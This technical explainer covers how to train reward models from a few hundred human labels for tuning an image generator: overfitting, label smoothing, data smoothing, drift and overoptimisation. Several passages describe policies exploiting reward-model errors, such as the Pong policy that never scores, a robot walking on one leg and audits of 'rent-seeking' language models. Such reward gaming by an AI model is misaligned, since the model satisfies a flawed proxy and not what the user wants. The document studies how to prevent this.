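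The program can also use the four random images per round suggested earlier to compare fresh and warm-started weights, without extra labels. In each round, it trains one reward model from each starting point on the same scores, then compares how well the two models predict the scores of the next round's random images. That gives 76 predictions for each starting point by the end, enough to detect only a large difference.

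### One-pass reward modelling

Updating once on each new batch takes the least compute, and the online method from Google DeepMind described earlier does this. However, each update may partly overwrite what the model learned from earlier labels. One way to prevent this is to store a summary of the old labels.

When the feedback is scores and the model has a linear head, the program can summarize all past feedback exactly in the matrix A = Σ + λI from the selection rules and a vector b, the sum of each score times its image's features. The best weights are A⁻¹b, so updating A and b after each new score gives the same weights as refitting on all the scores.

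Comparisons have no such exact summary, because the curvature of the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the weights. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, give an approximate one. Their method stores the current weights w and a matrix H, which starts as λI. For each comparison, let z be the difference between the two samples' features, and let y be 1 if the person chose the first sample and 0 otherwise. The update has five steps:

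1. Calculate p, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first sample.
2. Calculate the gradient, (p − y)z.
3. Add the new comparison's curvature to the stored matrix: M = H + η p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where η is the step size.
4. Change the weights to w − ηM⁻¹(p − y)z. If they are now longer than a fixed limit, move them to the nearest allowed point.
5. Recalculate p with the new weights, add p(1 − p)zzᵀ to H, and discard the comparison.

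H is essentially the Fisher information matrix from the selection rules, so it measures how much the old labels revealed about each direction. Suppose there is one feature, with w = 0, H = 1, η = 1 and z = 1, and the person chooses the first sample. The predicted probability of that choice was 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5, M is 1.25, and the weight rises to 0.4. If earlier labels had already raised H to 10, the same answer would raise the weight only to 0.05. New labels therefore change uncertain weights much more than well-established ones.

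Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights w* satisfy

√((w* − w)ᵀH(w* − w)) ≤ β

after every update. With d features and t comparisons, β grows roughly as √d × (log(t/δ))². The estimate is thus most precise in the directions about which the labels have been most informative. This bound is tighter than earlier bounds for full refitting, but that reflects a better analysis and doesn't mean that a single pass extracts more from the labels than refitting does.

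The proof assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. If engineers retrain the layers that produce the features, H no longer describes the right directions, and the program can't rebuild it without the discarded labels.

The guarantee also isn't much use for a budget of 400 comparisons. With 512 features and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the theorem sets λ at about 143,000. A single comparison adds at most 1 to H in any direction, so the starting value would far outweigh the data. All 400 comparisons could move the weights by no more than about 0.013. An engineer would have to choose a much smaller λ and give up the guarantee.

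Li and colleagues used far more labels in their experiments. They trained reward models on features from two language models, using 6,400 comparisons chosen from an existing collection either at random or by a selection rule. The table compares their method with standard training, which fits the reward model to the accumulated labels.

| Language model | Choice of comparisons | Standard: accuracy | Standard: time | One-pass: accuracy | One-pass: time |
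|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Random | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 69.0% | 1,456 s |
| Llama-3-8B | Selected | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 70.4% | 1,489 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 67.4% | 4,653 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Selected | 67.3% | 4,701 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was about as accurate as standard training and took less than a third of the time. Standard training was slightly more accurate in three of the four rows, but the differences are close to the variation between runs. With 4,096 features, the full matrix would have almost 17 million entries, so the researchers tested an approximation that never stores it, rather than the exact method in the theorem.

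With 400 comparisons and 512 features, the one-pass method would use more memory than storing every comparison, because its matrix has about 262,000 entries and the feature differences have about 205,000. Discarding the labels would also make it impossible to correct a mistaken answer, change the features or adjust for drift in the user's standards. One-pass updating makes more sense for a device that collects feedback for years, or for a service with millions of users, than for one person with a few hundred labels.

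## Overfitting from repeated use of the same labels

A small budget means that training uses the same labels many times, whichever weights each retraining starts from. Three separate things can go wrong. The network can memorise mistakes in the labels and become far too confident. It can train much more on old labels than on new ones. Held-out labels can become a misleading check if engineers use them too often.

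### Why reward gaps keep growing

When a reward model learns from scores, the squared error has a definite target. A network that memorises an image scored 7 outputs 7 and stops there, although the 7 may include a point of random noise. Comparisons have no such stopping point. If g is the reward of the preferred image minus the reward of the other one, the Bradley–Terry loss and its slope are

loss = log(1 + exp(−g))

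slope = −1 / (1 + exp(g))

The slope gets smaller as g grows but never reaches zero, so every further pass over the labels widens the gap. Suppose that training could adjust each gap separately, starting from 0 with a step size of 0.1:

| Passes | Reward gap | Predicted chance of the observed choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 56% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 99% |

A real network can't adjust every reward gap separately, because all images share its weights. But if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights ranks every pair as labelled, then scaling up all the rewards always improves the fit, and the best fit has infinite gaps. A linear head with 512 features can almost always separate 400 comparisons, including the ones the user got wrong.

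*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example in which a single label can make a policy choose the wrong option. Options A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The user compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison. If it does, the loss is lowest when C's learned reward is infinitely far above A's, and a policy trained on the learned rewards will choose C. The 1,000 comparisons between A and B don't prevent this, because they contain no information about C.

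### The oldest labels get the most passes

In the running example, a warm start would make 100 passes over first-round labels and only five over last-round labels, which would also distort the reward gaps. If the labels were comparisons and the table above applied, a first-round pair would end up with a gap of 2.2 and a last-round pair with a gap of 0.24, even if the user felt equally strongly about both. Counting repeats, the 100 labels from the first five rounds would make up 43% of the training examples processed, and the 100 from the last five rounds only 7%. This imbalance is separate from the weaker generalisation that Ash and Adams found after warm starts.

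Training from newly initialized weights removes the imbalance. A program that has to keep the old weights could instead train each round on the 20 new labels and 20 old ones drawn at random. With five passes per round, each first-round label would then get about 23 passes on average instead of 100.

Pass counts can also understate how often each label is reused when a program turns scores into comparisons. If it pairs each of 20 scored images with every other, each image appears in 19 pairs, so one pass over the pairs uses every score 19 times.

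### How a validation set wears out

Engineers usually detect overfitting with a validation set, which consists of labels that the network doesn't train on. When labels are scarce, this set is small and its results are noisy. If a reward model predicts 75% of ordinary comparisons correctly, its measured accuracy on 40 held-out comparisons has a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 40) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points. A single check of a finished network is noisy but unbiased. The bias comes from using the set to choose. Suppose the program saves 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the network from different stages of training, and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy. Even if all 20 have a true accuracy of 75%, some will do better by luck. The largest of 20 independent errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the chosen checkpoint would appear to be about 13 points better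 than it is, at 88%.

Checkpoints from the same run make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller, about 4 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.9. But it grows again if the program also tries several learning rates and network sizes, or repeats the search on the same 40 comparisons in every round.

Zhu and colleagues dealt with this by choosing checkpoints on a large validation set and reporting results on a separate test set. A budget of 400 labels is hardly enough for one such set, let alone two. Fixing the number of passes in advance, using simulations or earlier projects, takes fewer labels because the validation set then only has to check one network. Averaging checkpoints also avoids having to pick one. *Fake it till You Make it* (2025), which trains reward models for image generators, includes checkpoint averaging among the methods it compares and reports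 that ensembling and data augmentation generally did better than a single plain reward model.

### Why selected labels make a biased test

Selecting pairs by disagreement makes the labelled pairs harder than the generator's ordinary pairs. Suppose the reward model is right on 90% of undisputed pairs, which make up four-fifths of all pairs, and on 55% of disputed pairs. Its true accuracy is 83%, but its accuracy on a validation set of disputed pairs would be 55%. That figure may barely change as the reward model improves, because the rule keeps selecting newly disputed pairs. Selecting pairs with large reward gaps instead makes the reward model look more accurate than it is.

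Statisticians can sometimes correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of pair that the rule rarely picks, but only if every pair has some chance of being picked. A rule that always takes the 20 most disputed pairs gives the others no chance, so weighting can't correct for it.

Holding out a random sample from each round avoids the bias. If the program reserves two random comparisons per round, it has 40 by the end and trains on the other 360. The smaller training set raises the reward model's error by only about 5%, according to the √(d/n) rule of thumb. That increase seems worth accepting to find out whether the reward model works on the images that the generator normally makes. Taking all 40 from the first round would also leave 360 for training, but it would test the reward model only on images from the untuned generator.

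The program can avoid losing any training labels by testing the current reward model on each round's random comparisons before training on them, as with the four random images per round suggested earlier. This gives up only the benefit of selecting those pairs instead of drawing them at random, which is often small. But each round's comparisons test a different version of the network, so pooling them gives the average accuracy over the whole run, not the accuracy of the final reward model.

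### How many passes are too many

Researchers have often trained reward models built from large language models for only one pass over the labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that more passes clearly worsened the validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to half made little difference. *Command A* (2025), the paper on Cohere's language model, reports that reward models memorised their data and collapsed on a second pass. But *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly even after five passes.

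These reports may conflict partly because they use different measures. Accuracy depends only on which of the two rewards is higher, while the loss also depends on the gap between them. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly. If every gap is 1, its loss is 0.56. If further training stretches every gap to 4 without changing any ranking, the accuracy is still 75%, but the loss rises to 1.02, which is worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% for every pair. A rising validation loss isn't always a reason to stop, because uniform stretching does little harm if the program rescales the rewards before policy training. However, memorisation rarely stretches all the gaps equally.

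In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested the reward model on its own. They trained reward models on about 270,000 comparisons, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, and varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The table shows average scores on their benchmark. In most of its tasks, the reward model has to give the one correct answer a higher reward than three wrong ones.

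| Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second pass over the labels helped at the two lower learning rates, but every extra pass hurt at the highest one. Three passes at the lowest rate gave the same score as one pass at three times that rate. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that how far the weights move in total matters more than the number of passes.

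The overfitting hardly showed in the reported policy scores. When Malik and colleagues used reward models trained at the highest learning rate to pick the best of 16 answers, the model trained for three passes did 3.5 points worse than the one trained for a single pass. Yet policies trained against the two models scored 60.2 and 60.7. The researchers reported each policy's best checkpoint across several settings, which would hide any later decline from overoptimisation.

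Training for only one pass over the labels is the wrong rule for a small head. With 400 labels in batches of 20, one pass makes only 20 updates, which is probably too few for a network that starts from random weights. Christiano and colleagues made 200 passes over the initial labels in their Atari experiments. A small network needs some limit on its confidence other than the one-pass rule.

### Weight penalties and the 2017 rule

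Christiano and colleagues penalized large weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. If the training loss is 0.40, for example, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. The penalty should be stronger if the validation loss is above that range and weaker if it is below. On some tasks they also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training.

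Resampling already leaves out about 1/e of the labels for each member of the ensemble, so the program can use those labels for validation without removing any more from training.

These held-out labels came mostly from pairs chosen by disagreement, so the validation loss wasn't a fair estimate of the loss on ordinary clips. But the training labels were selected the same way, so the ratio between the two losses can still reveal memorisation. Keeping one setting within a wide range also causes less overfitting to the validation set than picking the best of many checkpoints. The main weakness is in the first rounds, because the program holds out only about seven of the first 20 labels. Even if all the reward gaps were 1, the average loss on those seven would have a standard error of about 0.16, the full width of the allowed range in the example.

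Christiano and colleagues also ran a version regularized only by dropout, without the weight penalty. They measured only how well the policy learned, so the experiment doesn't show how the penalty affected the reward model's accuracy.

The case with options A, B and C shows why a penalty should help. Suppose A won 731 of its 1,000 comparisons with B and lost its only comparison with C. Adding the sum of the squared rewards to the total loss gives rewards of about 0.37 for A, 0.26 for C and −0.63 for B, so A again has the highest reward. The penalty greatly reduces the effect of C's single win, but A's lead over B stays close to the true value of 1 because a thousand labels support it. A penalty half as strong would still leave C in first place, so the strength needs tuning.

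### Label smoothing

Another remedy is to change the target. Standard training tries to predict the observed choice with a probability of 100%. Label smoothing lowers the target to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number:

loss = −(1 − ε) × log P − ε × log(1 − P)

Here P is the predicted probability of the observed choice. The loss is lowest when P equals 1 − ε, which corresponds to a reward gap of

g = log((1 − ε) / ε)

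The best gap is 2.2 with ε = 0.1, 2.94 with ε = 0.05, and 4.6 with ε = 0.01. *Command A* reports a target of 0.999 for its most reliable comparisons, for which the best gap is 6.9.

Label smoothing resembles the 10% allowance for random answers from 2017, but it solves a different problem. Smoothing limits the reward gap, though a wrong label still produces a nearly full-sized gradient. The allowance shrinks that gradient but doesn't limit the gap, because widening the gap still reduces the loss a little. A program that uses both needs ε above 0.05. At 0.05, the smoothed target equals the allowance's 95% cap on the predicted probability, which the network can reach only with an infinite gap.

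*Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning via Aligned Experience Estimation* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used label smoothing in a method called SEER. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents a closely related method by many of the same researchers. Both methods also include a second technique, which keeps the policy close to actions that are well represented in the stored data. STAR's tests on simulated robots separate the effects of the two techniques. The first row gives scores and the others give success rates.

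| Task | Labels | Neither | Smoothing only | Policy technique only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 100 | 492 | 580 | 609 | 714 |
| Opening a window | 100 | 10% | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Sweeping an object into a hole | 4,000 | 42% | 51% | 60% | 81% |

Smoothing helped on all three tasks, with or without the other technique. The simulated judge never made a mistake, so the gain must have come from limiting the model's confidence rather than from compensating for wrong labels.

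However, these results all measure the policy's performance. STAR's most direct evidence about the reward model is a set of plots from two tasks, in which the learned reward followed the true reward more closely with smoothing than without it. SEER's tests of smoothing measured only the policy. Neither paper reports accuracy on held-out comparisons, so it isn't clear how much smoothing reduced overfitting.

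Both papers found that too much smoothing hurts, but they explain the best amount differently. In STAR's experiments, larger values of ε worked better on tasks with few labels, which Bai and colleagues attribute to more severe overfitting. In SEER's experiments, larger values worked better on easier tasks. But the easier tasks generally had fewer labels, so we can't tell from these results whether label count or task difficulty explains the pattern. STAR's default ε of 0.05 seems a reasonable starting point for 400 comparisons.

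Limiting the network's output is a simpler way to limit the gap in predicted reward. STAR and SEER both restrict the predicted reward for each step to between −1 and 1. This barely limits the gap in robot tasks, because rewards add up over a 50-step clip, so two clips can still differ by 100. For single images, the same restriction would limit the gap to 2 and the predicted probability to 88%.

Smoothing doesn't correct the ranking of A, B and C. With ε = 0.05, C's lead over A falls from infinity to 2.94, but C still ranks first. Smoothing treats every label the same, regardless of how many others support it, so it works best with a weight penalty.

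### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues wanted a method that smooths isolated labels more than well-supported ones. They first worked out why early stopping helps. If all rewards start equal, a single gradient step makes each option's reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, the totals are 461 for A, 1 for C and −462 for B, so C's one win can't put it first. But the totals also depend on how often the user saw each option. An option that wins 60 comparisons out of 100 gets 20, while one that wins 10 out of 10 gets only 10.

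Their method allows for longer training by changing the labels as well as the weights. After each pass, the program updates every label:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × predicted probability

With β = 0.7, a label of 1 and a prediction of 0.6 give a new label of 0.72. When many comparisons support a preference, the prediction moves towards the observed choices before the labels have changed much. A label that no other comparisons support has little effect on the reward, so the label drifts towards 0.5 and loses its influence.

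They tested this on Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers, using a 6-billion-parameter language model as the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, on its simulated choices. With standard training, the loss on test comparisons began to rise after one or two passes through the data, while with iterative smoothing it kept falling until training levelled off. This is direct evidence about the reward model, unlike the results for SEER and STAR.

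Iterative smoothing also improved the policies. With standard training, the gold reward started to fall after a few thousand steps of policy training, while with iterative smoothing it kept rising. Both policies used the reward-model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping alone does not explain the difference. In a second test on summaries, the reward models differed much less in accuracy, but the policies still differed clearly.

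The theory doesn't fully explain these results because it assumes that β times the number of passes is far below 1, whereas the language-model experiments used β = 0.7. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified setting, the method settles only when all rewards are equal and every label is 50%. Training for too long could therefore erase all of the user's feedback, so the method still needs a stopping rule. Zhu and colleagues restored the best checkpoint after every pass, which requires a reliable validation set.

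The method is also risky when labels reflect personal taste. A user might strongly dislike lens flare but see it in only one of 400 comparisons. The method would weaken that label just as it would weaken a mistaken one. The only test with few labels used 60 simulated comparisons among 10 or 20 options, and the researchers ran it once. A weight penalty also reduces the influence of isolated labels but doesn't rewrite them, so it seems the better first choice for a small head.

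## Keeping the reward model accurate while the policy changes

A reward model can also fail without overfitting. As the policy learns, it produces samples unlike the ones the user has judged. Because of this distribution shift, the reward model has to extrapolate.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

Suppose images can have any amount of fog from level 0 to level 4, and the user likes level 2 best. The untuned generator makes only levels 0 and 1. A linear head fitted to the user's scores for those images gives these predictions:

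| Fog level | User's score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |

The predictions are perfect for every image the user has scored, so a validation set of similar images would reveal no problem. But policy training continues to level 4, where the user's score is no better than at the start. A real reward model extrapolates in hundreds of directions, overrating some unfamiliar images and underrating others. Training moves the policy towards high predicted rewards, so it ends up producing the overrated images.

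Christiano and colleagues saw this when they trained a reward model only on labels from the start of a run. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same movements. The labels came from an untrained player, which presumably loses many points and wins few, so they would have contained much more information about losing than about winning. A shortage of labels probably wasn't the cause, since the reward model had about 5,000.

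Labels on the current policy's samples can correct such mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off in how long to train the policy before collecting new labels. Too little training wastes information in the existing labels, while too much takes the policy into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

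Wolf and colleagues studied how overoptimisation changes over several rounds of new labels. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million, and a gold reward with 7 billion parameters took the place of the human. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

1. The latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward labelled the better one.
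2. A new reward model trained on the labels for five passes.
3. The policy trained against that reward model for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the researchers measured its gold reward on 2,000 other instructions.

They ran nearly every version with eight random seeds. To compare policies that had changed by the same amount, they plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the original policy:

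KL = average of log(P_now(x) / P_start(x))

Here x is a sample from the current policy, and the two probabilities are the chances of producing x now and at the start. Suppose 10% of a generator's images used to be foggy and now all of them are, with no other change. Each image it makes is now ten times as likely as before, so the KL is log 10, or 2.3. For text, the logarithms add over the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer. A KL of 200 over 256 tokens, the longest answer allowed, is 0.78 per token, so each token is typically about twice as likely as it was at the start.

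In the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL passed about 200, and it eventually became negative. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original weights still had a positive gold reward at those KL values. The KL penalty used in training subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at a KL of 200, so the improvement must have come mainly from better reward models. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained in the fourth.

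Part of the remaining problem did not show up in the average rewards. Wolf and colleagues also put the two sets of rewards on the same scale and compared their full distributions, which moved apart again at high KL in every round, most rapidly in the first. Errors among the highest rewards matter most because training moves the policy toward outputs that receive those rewards.

The experiment also compared training the reward model on all labels so far, on only the latest round's labels, and on an equal sample from every round. By round four, the first method used 4,000 comparisons and the other two used 1,000 each. Keeping all labels worked best, most clearly at a KL of 50 to 200, and its advantage had already appeared in round two. The equal sample did only slightly better than the latest labels, even though it covered the output of four policies, so the number of labels probably mattered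 more than their mix of ages. The version using only the latest labels ran with four seeds instead of eight, so its results are less certain.

Wolf and colleagues also tried keeping old reward models instead of old labels. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the predictions or weights from all rounds did about as well as using the newest model alone. With the larger models, averaging the predictions or taking the lowest one did nearly as well as training on all the labels, which is simpler.

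### Why a window can also be right

The 2017 Atari system trained its reward model continuously on the latest 3,000 labels and discarded older ones. Christiano and colleagues wanted new labels, which might apply to a different kind of behaviour, to have enough influence as the total grew. They didn't test the system without this sliding window.

This choice conflicts less with Wolf and colleagues' results than it seems to. The Atari labels arrived more slowly as training went on, so by the end of a run, the last 3,000 of the 5,500 labels still covered more than four-fifths of the run. The window mainly removed clips from near the start of training, when the policy played almost at random. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, a window of 3,000 would have kept three of the four rounds.

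The best choice also depends on how flexible the reward model is. Suppose the user in the fog example now scores images at levels 3 and 4, giving them a 7 and a 4. The next reward model could take any of these forms:

| Labels kept | Form of the reward model | Level with the highest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Latest two | Straight line | 0 |
| All four | Straight line | None (all levels get 5.5) |
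| All four | Curve with a squared term | 2 |

Fitted to only the latest labels, the line slopes downwards and predicts a score of 16 for an image without fog. The generator would then return to clear images, and the next round could send it back to thick fog. The curve fits all four scores exactly and finds the user's favourite level, although the user hasn't seen an image at that level yet.

A window of recent labels can work with a straight-line reward model if the generator moves in small steps. Recent labels would then show that more fog is better below level 2 and worse above it, so the generator would settle near level 2. But retraining doesn't always settle. Wolf and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the policy's samples, and policy training generally breaks that condition.

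A very short window may also reinforce the reward model's errors. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this can happen when the model is retrained on samples that exploit those errors. In one simulation, a small reward network was trained on a window of 50 samples, with five new ones in each of 4,000 rounds. The policy first moved towards the best possible action, then drifted away from it. The drift was especially likely when the reward network was too small to represent the true reward.

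Their remedy uses the change in predictions from one retraining to the next. For scores, it is

adjusted reward = r_new(x) + γ × (r_new(x) − r_old(x))

where γ is a positive constant. If retraining lowers an image's predicted score from 9 to 7, the adjustment takes off another 2γ, because an image whose score has just fallen is probably still overrated. A similar method for comparisons gave a modest improvement on a small language model. Its answers won 242 blind comparisons with those from standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. A version that used the simulated judge's true preferences did better, winning 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties, but with a human judge this would require extra labels.

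### Giving old labels different weights

A program can also keep every label but give more weight to those whose samples resemble the current policy's. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this with importance weighting, which weights each label by the probability of its sample under the current policy divided by the sample's probability under the old one. The method reached a higher final reward than standard training without collecting new labels.

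For example, suppose that 10% of the images the user scored were foggy, but now half of the generator's images are. Each foggy image would get a weight of 5, and each clear one a weight of 0.56. The reward model then concentrates on what the generator currently makes, but fewer labels do most of the work. A common measure of this cost is

effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

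With 400 scores, this comes to 144. Weighting also can't help with images that the old generator never made.

Other methods give the reward model information about the current policy without more labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the latest policy's unlabelled answers, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds the policy's internal activations to the reward model's input. These methods may slow the loss of accuracy, but they can't provide information about what the user thinks of a new kind of image.

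### When the user's taste changes

Wolf and colleagues' gold reward did not change over time, which favoured keeping all the labels. A real user might love fog in the first session and be bored with it by the fifth, and the early labels would then no longer match the user's preferences, besides being old.

*Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) reduces a label's weight by a constant factor for each time step of its age. With a factor of 0.8, for example, a label from three time steps ago has a weight of 0.51. The method was tested in a simulation with 20 comparisons per time step, where the true preferences changed gradually during the middle third of the run. Discounting old labels and using only a window of recent ones both predicted the final preferences much better than weighting all labels equally. The window needed more training steps to perform about as well as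 discounting.

Son and colleagues also trained Llama 2 with DPO on labels from one simulated judge followed by labels from another. Discounting raised accuracy on the second judge's preferences by up to 20 percentage points when the judges disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late. On one dataset, equal weights did just as well when the switch affected no more than about 70% of the labels. Discounting also matched equal weights when preferences didn't change.

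With far fewer labels, discounting could be more costly. For 20 rounds of 20 scores, the effective numbers are:

| Factor per round | Weight of a first-round score | Effective number of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 368 |
| 0.8 | 0.01 | 176 |
| 0.5 | Almost 0 | 60 |

A factor of 0.95 protects against gradual change with little loss of accuracy. A window of the last five rounds leaves only 100 labels, which would raise the error of a linear head with 20 features from 0.22 to 0.45, according to the √(d/n) rule of thumb for comparisons. If the user's taste changed abruptly 100 labels ago, keeping all the labels would miss about three-quarters of the change. The window would then be more accurate if a typical reward gap changed by more than about 0.5, which is enough to turn an even choice into a 62% preference.

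If the user has only become stricter, a separate offset for each round can correct for it without discarding any scores. The repeat scores suggested earlier can help distinguish greater strictness from a change in taste. If foggy images have lost points while clear ones have gained them, the user's taste has changed, and a window or a stronger discount makes sense.

### Rescoring stored experience

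A predicted reward can become outdated whenever the reward model changes, even though a user's labels remain valid as long as their taste stays the same. This is a problem for policies that train repeatedly on stored experience. Suppose the program stored a robot's movement with a predicted reward of 0.8, and new labels then lower the prediction to 0.1. The policy will keep learning from the incorrect 0.8 unless the program replaces it.

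The 2017 system avoided this problem by training the policy only on fresh behaviour, which requires much more experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) kept the old experience and recalculated all its rewards after every reward-model update. This requires no human effort because the program runs the new reward model on the stored data.

PEBBLE also has the robot explore before the first question. An untrained robot mostly makes random movements, which are hard for a person to compare. For the first 10,000 steps, PEBBLE therefore gives the robot a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

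exploration reward = log(distance to the k-th nearest stored state)

The robot earns a high reward for reaching a posture far from any it has been in before. This makes the first clips the person sees more varied, and the policy can also use this experience once the reward model has scored it.

After exploration, PEBBLE alternates between collecting labels and training the policy. For the simulated walking and running robots, it collected a batch of labels every 20,000 steps. With 1,400 simulated labels, it performed as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. An updated version of the 2017 method performed worse than its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with as many as 2,100 labels. PEBBLE also matched training on the true reward in six robot-arm tasks, although the hardest ones required tens of thousands of labels.

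Lee and colleagues tested the two parts separately on a four-legged robot. Recalculating the rewards improved performance considerably, and exploration improved it further. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 of their own comparisons, whereas a 2017 experiment used 900. This comparison is rough because the simulations differed and the evidence is a video. In another task, a robot trained on the standard hand-written reward got the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 human comparisons taught it to use both.

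Exploration matters less for a pretrained image generator. A generator that trains only on new images doesn't need the rewards for old images recalculated, but recalculating them helps measure progress. If the average predicted score rises from 7.0 in one round to 7.5 in the next, the images may have improved, or the reward model may now give higher scores to the same images. Scoring both sets with the newest reward model removes this ambiguity.

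### Restarting the policy

The policy's weights can also preserve old mistakes. Wolf and colleagues compared three ways to start each round of policy training:

- return to the original policy
- continue from the latest policy
- start partway between the previous round's starting weights and its final weights

Restarting from the original policy was the most robust approach. Policies that continued from the latest weights overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover, and their average gold rewards were no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Policies that restarted used the same method of sampling labels and improved every round, so that method doesn't explain the failure.

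Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety after prolonged training. If a generator produces almost only thick fog, a better reward model has few clear images to reward, and comparisons between nearly identical images provide little information. Starting partway between the old weights produced steady improvement on average, especially with the larger reward model, but it didn't fix the runs that had overoptimised badly.

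The KL penalty didn't prevent this drift, because in the versions that didn't restart, it applied only to the distance from the policy at the start of each round. The policy could therefore move a little further from the original every round without being penalized for earlier moves.

Asghari and colleagues got good results without restarting the policy. Their online procedure penalised distance from an anchor, a running average of the policy's weights. This penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it can eventually go. They also updated the reward model much more often than Wolf and colleagues, whose policies had 6,000 training steps to exploit the same reward model errors.

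Restarting takes computing time but none of the user's time, because the labels still contain everything the user has taught. But it limits how far the policy can improve in a single round. For the image generator, continuing from the previous weights seems reasonable while the user's scores keep rising. If the scores fall, the program should return to a generator saved before the decline, or to the original if no good copy exists.

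### Stopping to collect new labels

Wolf and colleagues could detect overoptimisation because they had a gold reward. With a real user, the program needs other signs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests monitoring KL and the disagreement within an ensemble. Both need no new labels, but neither measures quality. A generator can move far in a direction the user likes, and the members of an ensemble can all make the same mistake.

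The user's scores for randomly chosen images provide a more direct test. Suppose individual scores typically differ from the predictions by 1.5 points. The average of a round's four scores then has a standard error of 0.75, so a one-point overestimate in a single round could easily be chance. The same average overestimate over four rounds, or 16 scores, would be fairly strong evidence that policy training is going too far.

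A practical procedure for each round is:

1. Save copies of the generator at regular intervals during policy training.
2. Stop when ensemble disagreement on new images is well above its level on the last scored batch, or after a fixed number of steps.
3. Ask the user to score images from the stopped generator, including some random ones.
4. Refit the reward model on all the scores. If the new images scored worse than earlier ones, continue from a saved copy.

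The scores for disappointing images are worth keeping because they correct the errors that the policy exploited. In the fog example, the low score at level 4 corrects the reward model's prediction that more fog is always better. But twenty nearly identical foggy images would waste most of a round, so the batch should also include images from copies of the policy saved earlier in training.

Frequent small checks are probably better than rare large ones. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares audits that penalise a policy when it exploits its reward model. With the same expected penalty, frequent mild audits improved answer quality, while rare severe ones barely changed it. For example, a penalty of 1 on 20% of answers has the same expected value as a penalty of 10 on 2%. The audits changed the policy's reward directly and didn't retrain the reward model, so the result only indirectly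 supports collecting a few labels every round.

With a fixed schedule, like the one Ye and Benton used, the program doesn't have to detect exactly when quality starts to fall. It can shorten the interval if the user's scores repeatedly fall below the predictions, and lengthen it if the scores match them. With 20 scores per round, it should change the interval slowly, because one unusual batch could otherwise halve or double the amount of policy training.
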